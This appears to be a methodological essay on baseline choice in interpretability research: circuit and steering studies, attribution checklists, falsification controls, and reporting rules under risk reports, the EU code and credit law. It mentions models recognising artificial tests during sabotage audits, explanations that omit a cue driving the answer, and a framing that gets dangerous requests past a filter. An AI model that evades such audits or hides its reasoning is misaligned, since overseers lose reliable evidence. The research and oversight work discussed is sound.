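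Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but they generally worked on each other's tokens. The connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. As a check, the researchers ran the same tests on other small models they had trained to use two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

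Analysts can test how far a circuit depends on its baseline by finding it with one baseline and measuring its faithfulness with another. Researchers have run the same kind of transfer test by changing the prompts instead of the baseline. Analysts need to keep only the connections the search selected, because keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

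Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, ran this kind of test on baselines for ESM-3, a model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Some proteins contain nearly the same segment twice. The researchers hid an amino acid in one copy, which the model could fill in by looking at the other. They then corrupted the other copy in four ways:

- replacing each amino acid with the most similar one
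- replacing half of them with the least similar ones
- shuffling their order
- replacing them all with mask tokens

In these approximate repeats, the circuits that reached 85% faithfulness varied in size. The similar replacements gave the smallest circuit, and the larger circuits contained most of it. Circuits found with one counterfactual were also about as faithful when the researchers tested them with another.

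The researchers had linked some neurons to biological concepts such as chemical similarity, but these links might have been an artefact of using similar amino acids as replacements. They repeated the search with shuffled segments and found 83.29% of the original neurons again, including 73.5% of those linked to biological concepts. Some neurons may be missing because of noise, since even with the original counterfactual, only 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in at least one of five runs appeared in four or more.

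This is good evidence that the main mechanism doesn't depend on how the analyst removes the repeat. But all four counterfactuals remove the same information, so we can infer little from their agreement about what would happen with a different contrast.

A finding about behaviour can hold when the contrast changes, even if a finding about components doesn't. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the target prompts fixed in Gemma-2-2B and changed only the contrasting ones. For toxic text, switching the contrasting prompts to unrelated web text cut the overlap in connections to 0.07, so a claim about which connections carry toxicity depends on the contrast. The steering vectors still had cosine similarities of at least 0.60 with the original and changed toxicity in a similar way.

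Using unrelated text as the baseline made the steering effect for sycophancy disappear. The sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions and the unrelated text was not, so the method could not separate sycophancy from the question format. This result is a reason to reject unrelated text as a baseline for this task, not evidence against the original finding.

### Whether disagreement is a defect

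Some researchers argue that we should expect different baselines to give different results, because changing the baseline changes the question. Higgs and colleagues repeated an integrated-gradients analysis with another baseline and got different results about which variables mattered. They conclude that neither set of results is wrong and that "only the question differs".

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of explaining a model's output for an older man. Comparing him with the general population shows which features matter for older men relative to everyone else, while comparing him with other older men shows what distinguishes him within that group. On this view, averaging the two sets of scores would be a mistake, because the result would reflect a comparison with a mixed population that nobody asked about.

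*FRInGe* (2026) is more favourable to averaging, which it says reduces dependence on any single baseline. It calls the baseline "not a benign implementation detail". But an average can hide a reversal in the individual results, as it can with control vectors.

If baselines give different results only because analysts use them to answer different questions, baselines used for the same question should give similar results. In the protein study, they largely did. But Braun and colleagues wrote contrasts for the same trait in seven ways, and the resulting steering vectors differed far more than chance could explain. Saying that the seven versions addressed different questions would only conceal that the trait was poorly defined. An analyst could excuse any failed replication this way, so analysts have to state their question before they see the results.

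The opposing view is that an analyst should test every contrast that readers would take a safety claim to cover, because such claims usually omit their baseline and so seem general. Someone who reads that "five heads control refusal" will assume that this applies to requests about weapons as well as locks. Testing every contrast is a reasonable requirement for an unqualified claim, but too strict for a narrow one. The finding that an educational framing gets dangerous requests past a filter is true and useful even though the framing makes no difference to harmless requests.

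Which view is right depends on whether the report names the contrast behind its finding. If it does, it needs to show that the result holds for several baselines that make that contrast, and it must state the contrast wherever it states the finding, including in the summary. If it doesn't, it needs to give the range of results across all the contrasts readers would assume. If the result reverses within that range, the general claim is false.

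### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them, and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. That figure depends on how readers understand verbs such as "encodes", and they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. Still, the figure supports the worry that readers will generalise beyond the evidence.

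They classify claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, in which evidence for one kind of claim does not justify claims higher on the ladder. The first three columns of the table follow their refusal example. The last column adds the question we can answer by changing the baseline.

| Kind of claim | Evidence | What it supports | What changing the baseline tests |
|---|---|---|---|
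| Association | A probe predicts refusal from activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the probe relies on another difference between the examples |
| Intervention | Replacing the activations changes the refusal rate | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether the effect depends on the replacement values |
| Counterfactual | An account of what would have happened on one prompt if only the activation had changed | This change would have made the model refuse this prompt | Whether the result depends on the alternative activation chosen |

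Testing a finding against more baselines makes the evidence for it more reliable, but doesn't make it evidence for a stronger kind of claim. For example, a probe that works with twenty sets of negatives still doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Why a small range can mislead

A small range over badly chosen baselines is weak evidence that a finding doesn't depend on its baseline. Suppose a tester picks two baselines for the filter, the empty request and a harmless request with the same educational framing. Both score 0, as does the actual request, so the measured change is zero each time. The result is the same for both baselines, but neither comparison shows that the framing lets the request through. Meng and colleagues' checks on where GPT-2 XL stores facts had a similar gap, because every check used noise.

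Including bad options can also make a sound finding look fragile. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) cites a criticism that one published multiverse analysis overstated uncertainty because most of the combinations of choices it included were inferior. The paper advises leaving out nonsensical and redundant combinations. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known multiverse analyses, keeping only the specifications that fit causal assumptions someone would defend. One finding still looked fragile, but another had looked unstable because of specifications that those assumptions ruled out. In the third case, the same estimates led to the opposite verdict on fragility.

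The range also doesn't show how the results are distributed. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) proposes looking for clusters and checking whether a reported result is typical of the whole set. If five types of noise give a head a recovery of about 5% and one counterfactual prompt gives 38%, the average is about 10%, which is close to neither. The five noise results shouldn't count for more than the counterfactual result, because they are nearly the same baseline run five times.

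## Reporting the baseline and enforcing the report

A range of results means little if readers can't see which baselines produced it and which ones the analyst left out. To judge a finding, a reader needs six things:

- the exact baseline, meaning the actual prompts, data or values and not just a label such as "neutral text"
- the reason for choosing it
- every other baseline the analyst tried
- the result with each one
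- the controls, including how many there were and what effect each had
- the prompts, code and model version needed to repeat the work

Missing information of this kind has already made findings hard to judge. Anthropic did not report how many control vectors it used in its Opus 4.6 audit, and only someone with the code could have found the threshold error in the 2025 deception probe.

### A checklist for attribution studies

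Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use integrated gradients, Shapley values or similar methods. Six of the items directly concern the baseline. The last column of the table is based on their sample report for a model that predicts loan defaults.

| Item | What the analyst should state | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| R3. Reference | The single baseline, or the dataset it comes from and the number of samples | Training data, 1,000 samples |
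| R4. Value function | How the method fills in absent features | Independent replacement |
| R5. Path or sampling | The path from baseline to input and the number of steps, or how the method samples groups of features | An exact method for decision trees |
| R6. Axioms | Which mathematical guarantees hold with this baseline | Several, including that the scores add up to the difference in output |
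| R7. Approximation | Sample sizes, random seeds and estimated error | Exact, with no sampling error |
| R10. Known failure modes | Which known problems could affect this case | Income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

An analyst who followed the checklist would have to say which kind of SHAP values they reported. But no item requires them to explain why they chose the baseline or report what happens with a different one. The sample report includes a warning that the correlation can distort scores under independent replacement, but no conditional scores for comparison.

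The entry "no sampling error" also needs qualifying, because the calculation is exact only for those 1,000 reference records. Another 1,000 would give slightly different scores. For a linear model, the typical error in a feature's average is 1/√1,000, or about 3%, of the feature's standard deviation. With only 20 reference records, it would be 22%.

Sarpong and Commey count baseline dependence as a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline, or if they present a result that depends on it as the only correct one. This standard is reasonable for a narrow claim, but a safety report could meet it and still leave readers to assume that its finding holds for comparisons nobody made. Their checklist also excludes mechanistic interpretability, so it doesn't cover patching, circuit tests or steering.

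### What would prove a mechanistic claim wrong

Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes in *What Would Falsify It?* that researchers decide in advance which control result would defeat a claim about a model's internal workings. The test case is whether a model's explanation of its own answer draws on whatever caused the answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt in which an expert endorsed a wrong option made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. In three of the four models tested, the explanation gave the endorsement as a reason at most 1.8% of the time.

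The models might still have used the cue while explaining themselves, without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh pairs each kind of internal evidence for this with a control that could undermine that evidence.

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Another possible cause | Control result that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | Those components matter for any text | Other components of the same kind, layer and general importance account for as much |
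| Patching activations from the answering run changes the explanation run | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue change it by the same amount |
| A direction in the activations predicts the cue | The model stores the information but doesn't use it | A direction fitted to shuffled cue labels has an equal effect |

The analyst then counts only what the control fails to reproduce:

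specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control.

In the strongest case, a direction fitted to predict the cue had a larger effect than a matched random direction in all three repeats. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction in the same way but scrambled the cue labels, so that it could not represent which option the expert had endorsed. This direction still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the claim failed this control even though it had passed the random one.

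A claim that fails its control counts as "not established" rather than false, because the model might use the cue in a way the experiment didn't test. To avoid searching for a favourable result, Eftekharizadeh also chose where to intervene before seeing any effects, ran the final test once on questions set aside for it, and reported the methods that failed.

The comparison must also isolate the variable named in the claim. A fourth model passed its control on one measure, but the contrast changed both which option the cue named and whether the cue agreed with the model's answer. The intervention and its control also changed the activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass and both problems, and did not change the criterion.

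### A sample report for a refusal finding

These proposals cover the reference and the controls, but a reader also needs results with other references. The following report on the invented lock-picking chatbot includes all three.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Attention head 12.3 helps the chatbot tell questions about other people's locks from questions about the user's own |
| Output measured | Logit of "Sorry" minus logit of "First", averaged over 200 questions about picking locks that played no part in choosing the head |
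| Baseline | The same questions with "her" changed to "my" |
| Reason | The claim is about ownership, and nothing else in the question changes |
| Other planned baselines | The same change starting from "his" or "their" |
| Exploratory baseline | Noise on the word "her", which might also disrupt later components |
| Test of scope | "Pick" changed to "paint", which makes the question harmless without changing the owner |
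| Controls | 50 random changes of the same size as the patch, with recoveries from −6% to 8% |
| What would defeat the claim | A recovery no higher than the controls' with any of the three planned baselines |
| Plan | Filed before the final run, with no baseline dropped since |
| Materials | Model version, all prompts, code and random seeds |

The results table gives the scores behind each recovery.

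| Change to the prompt | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Her" to "my" | 4.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 | 37.5% |
| "His" to "my" | 3.9 | −4.1 | −1.3 | 35.0% |
| "Their" to "my" | 3.6 | −3.8 | −1.4 | 32.4% |
| Noise on "her" | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.7% |
| "Pick" to "paint" | 4.0 | −5.0 | −4.6 | 4.4% |

The claim about ownership passes, with recoveries between 32% and 38% for all three planned baselines. None of the 50 controls comes close to the 37.5% they were matched to, so the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. The broader claim that head 12.3 controls refusal would fail, because the head recovers almost nothing when the harmless version changes the act instead of the owner.

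The summary should mention the noise result even though it doesn't refute the claim, because a researcher who used only noise would have discarded the head. A fair summary might read: "When we compare questions about someone else's lock with questions about the user's own, head 12.3 recovers about a third of the difference in refusal score. It recovers little when we use noise instead." This takes only two sentences, so companies can't reasonably cite lack of space as a reason to leave the baseline out of a system card.

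### Conferences and journals

Large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS already have authors complete a checklist with general questions on code, data, statistical significance and similar matters. For any paper that explains a model's behaviour, they could also ask which baselines the authors tried and where the results for each appear. Sarpong and Commey present their checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and a conference would have to extend it to methods that intervene inside the model.

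Journals could go further by using registered reports. Researchers submit their question and method before running the study, reviewers criticise the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Reviewers see the plan early, so they can point out a missing baseline while there is still time to include it.

Having reviewers approve a plan before the experiment works less well when experiments are quick to run. Someone studying a small open model could run the whole experiment in an afternoon and write the plan afterwards. Reviewers could make this harder by supplying new prompts after they approve the plan, so that researchers would have to commit to their baselines before seeing the prompts.

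### Risk reports and outside reviewers

An interpretability finding can support a much larger claim. One of the four main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is that an alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The assessment combined interpretability investigations with simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside testing. Another claim is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.

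METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rated both claims in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the assessment found no evidence of such goals and considered the supporting analysis sufficient. It was uncertain whether the model could hide them, and found significant issues with the reasoning that it could not. It objected that the model might recognise artificial tests and that Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour.

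Anthropic tried to measure that effect with its steering experiments, but METR's review doesn't discuss their baselines or control vectors. METR could reasonably have asked how many control vectors Anthropic used and what each one did. It put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic and learned details that were not in the report. For example, an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, and a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems.

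Outside review can also change what a company writes. Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's comments, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. In the second edition of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR raised the rating for a claim about how Anthropic trains its models from "significant issues" to "sufficient".

METR was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. METR wants to limit that power to redactions in future. It also recommends that companies set aside some alignment tests and never use them to improve a model, so that good results on those tests are more informative. Reviewers could similarly keep a few baseline contrasts secret until the company has finished its own analysis, then ask it to run them.

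Reviewers could apply such a rule to several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### The EU code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers the most advanced models, does not require companies to use interpretability methods or to report baselines for those they do use. The "human baselines" it mentions are people's scores on the tests given to models. Its examples of ways to evaluate a model include benchmarks, simulations and attempts to break safeguards, but not interpretability.

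However, the chapter defines a model evaluation broadly, as a technique for assessing systemic risk. A steering experiment arguably counts as one if a company relies on it to argue that its model isn't hiding dangerous behaviour. Several general provisions would then be relevant to the experiment's baseline.

| Provision | What it covers now | What it could mean for baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results free of methodological flaws, shown for example by controlling for confounders and rerunning tests under different conditions | Results with other baselines and with control vectors |
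| Reproducibility | Consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | The reference prompts and the code that processes them |
| Measure 7.3 | All evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, how the company ran the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each | Every baseline the company tried, including those with awkward results |
| Measure 10.1 | Records of key decisions, and reasons for some choices of method, available to regulators on request | The reason for choosing each baseline |
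| Appendix 3.4 | Access to activations and gradients for evaluators, where appropriate | A rerun with a baseline the evaluator chooses |

Regulators would see far more of this than the public. Companies give the EU's AI Office their full model report, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish just a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The chapter also provides for companies to interpret it in line with the AI Office's guidance, so the office could explain what internal validity means for an interpretability finding without waiting for a new code.

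CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act itself is binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to enforce the relevant rules since August 2, 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

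### California's frontier AI law

California's Senate Bill 53 takes effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its fullest disclosure rules to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card. The disclosure rules set no requirements for interpretability methods, and a committee analysis for the California Assembly calls the bill's approach "very light-touch".

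Two provisions could still affect how companies report baselines. The law encourages, but doesn't require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, so it would reinforce any reporting standard that companies adopted among themselves. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that published a reassuring steering result while hiding that an equally good contrast had given the opposite result might break this rule. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company that had tried only one contrast could probably rely on that exemption.

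Lawmakers have good reason not to require companies to use interpretability, since the methods are immature and nobody could specify which ones a safe developer should use. But that doesn't justify letting companies omit the baseline when they cite an interpretability result as evidence of safety. Lawmakers could require those companies to name the comparison behind the result and report the other comparisons they tried.

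### How US credit law chose its comparison groups

Regulators have faced a version of this problem before. In the United States, a lender that turns down a credit application must give specific reasons. The rule exists because applicants benefit from learning, for example, that the problem was a recent change of job or too much existing debt, according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. A lender that uses a scoring system has to work out which factors lowered the applicant's score, and the answer depends on whose scores it uses for comparison.

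The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, names two acceptable comparison groups. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who barely passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It can also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison.

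The two groups can give different reasons for the same denial. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60 points.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Existing debt | 12 | 20 | 21 |
| Time in current job | 7 | 16 | 12 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 65 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant falls furthest short on time in the current job (9 points) and existing debt (8). Compared with all applicants, the largest gaps are in payment history (12) and existing debt (9). A lender that gives two reasons could therefore cite existing debt with either time in the current job or payment history, and follow the commentary either way. Because this scoring system only adds up points, each gap is also the size of the corresponding Shapley value under independent replacement, with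 the same group as the reference.

The example shows that a regulator can specify acceptable baselines without prescribing an algorithm. Comparison with applicants who only just passed is especially useful because it shows a rejected applicant what separates a denial from an approval. The equivalent for a refusal finding would be comparison with requests the model only just agrees to answer, which would often be more informative than comparison with an average over all harmless requests. The commentary also requires lenders to give reasons that describe factors they actually scored, and to include every principal reason. An AI regulator could similarly require a company to show that its model uses the feature the company reports, which a probe alone can't show.

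Other parts of the precedent fit interpretability poorly. A credit score has a fixed list of factors with points for each, whereas researchers have to identify the relevant parts of a neural network before they can compare anything. Lenders can calculate averages from real applicants, but researchers have no agreed population of deceptive and honest conversations to average over. Although "substantially similar" is a workable test when two methods produce short lists of reasons, it would be hard to apply to two circuits that share 40% of their connections.

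The commentary doesn't require lenders to tell applicants which group they used. This may be acceptable in a letter meant to help one person understand a decision. It would be a poor model for safety reports, because a developer free to choose between two permitted baselines without naming its choice could pick the one that made its model look safer.

### Objections to a reporting rule

The compute required is a serious objection, but mainly to running the controls. In a steering audit with 100 scenarios, testing four evaluation vectors takes 400 runs, while testing 50 control vectors in both directions takes 10,000. Companies could reserve control sets that large for findings that affect whether they release a model. The EU code already applies this principle by making the expected level of detail proportional to the risk. Companies can state which baselines and controls they used with almost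 no effort, so they have little excuse for omitting them from even a minor finding.

Authors may also fill in a checklist without thinking. Sarpong and Commey's own sample report for the loan model omits the stability measure that their checklist calls for, which suggests that gaps are easy to miss. A form that requires numbers is harder to complete by rote than one with a question about whether the author "considered alternative baselines". Someone also has to read the answers and be able to send them back, as METR did.

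It is harder to stop a company from choosing baselines it knows will pass. Suppose ten baselines would be reasonable for a claim and the finding holds with only three of them. A company that has privately tried all ten could list only those three and report that they all support the finding. Filing the list in advance doesn't help if the company ran the experiments first. But if a reviewer draws two of the ten at random, both will support the finding only about 7% of the time (3/10 × 2/9). So even a few baselines chosen by a reviewer would be a strong check, provided the reviewer knows enough to list all the reasonable ones.

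This check conflicts somewhat with full publication. Once a company publishes its contrast prompts, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could learn to recognise them. Companies could publish the prompts behind their main results and share the held-back prompts only with reviewers and regulators.

Outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a closed model, even with every prompt and all the code, because they don't have the weights. Publishing the method still helps because they can try it on an open model, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GLM-5. The Institute's bookshelf result raises doubts about the method but can't establish what happened inside Claude.

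Someone outside the company has to run the experiment on the closed model to settle it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, discuss technical safeguards that would protect both the evaluators and the developer's proprietary data during remote evaluations. The EU code already calls for giving outside evaluators adequate access to the most advanced models, with some exceptions, and this access can include the models' activations. An evaluator with that access could retest a company's finding with a new baseline without holding a copy of the weights.
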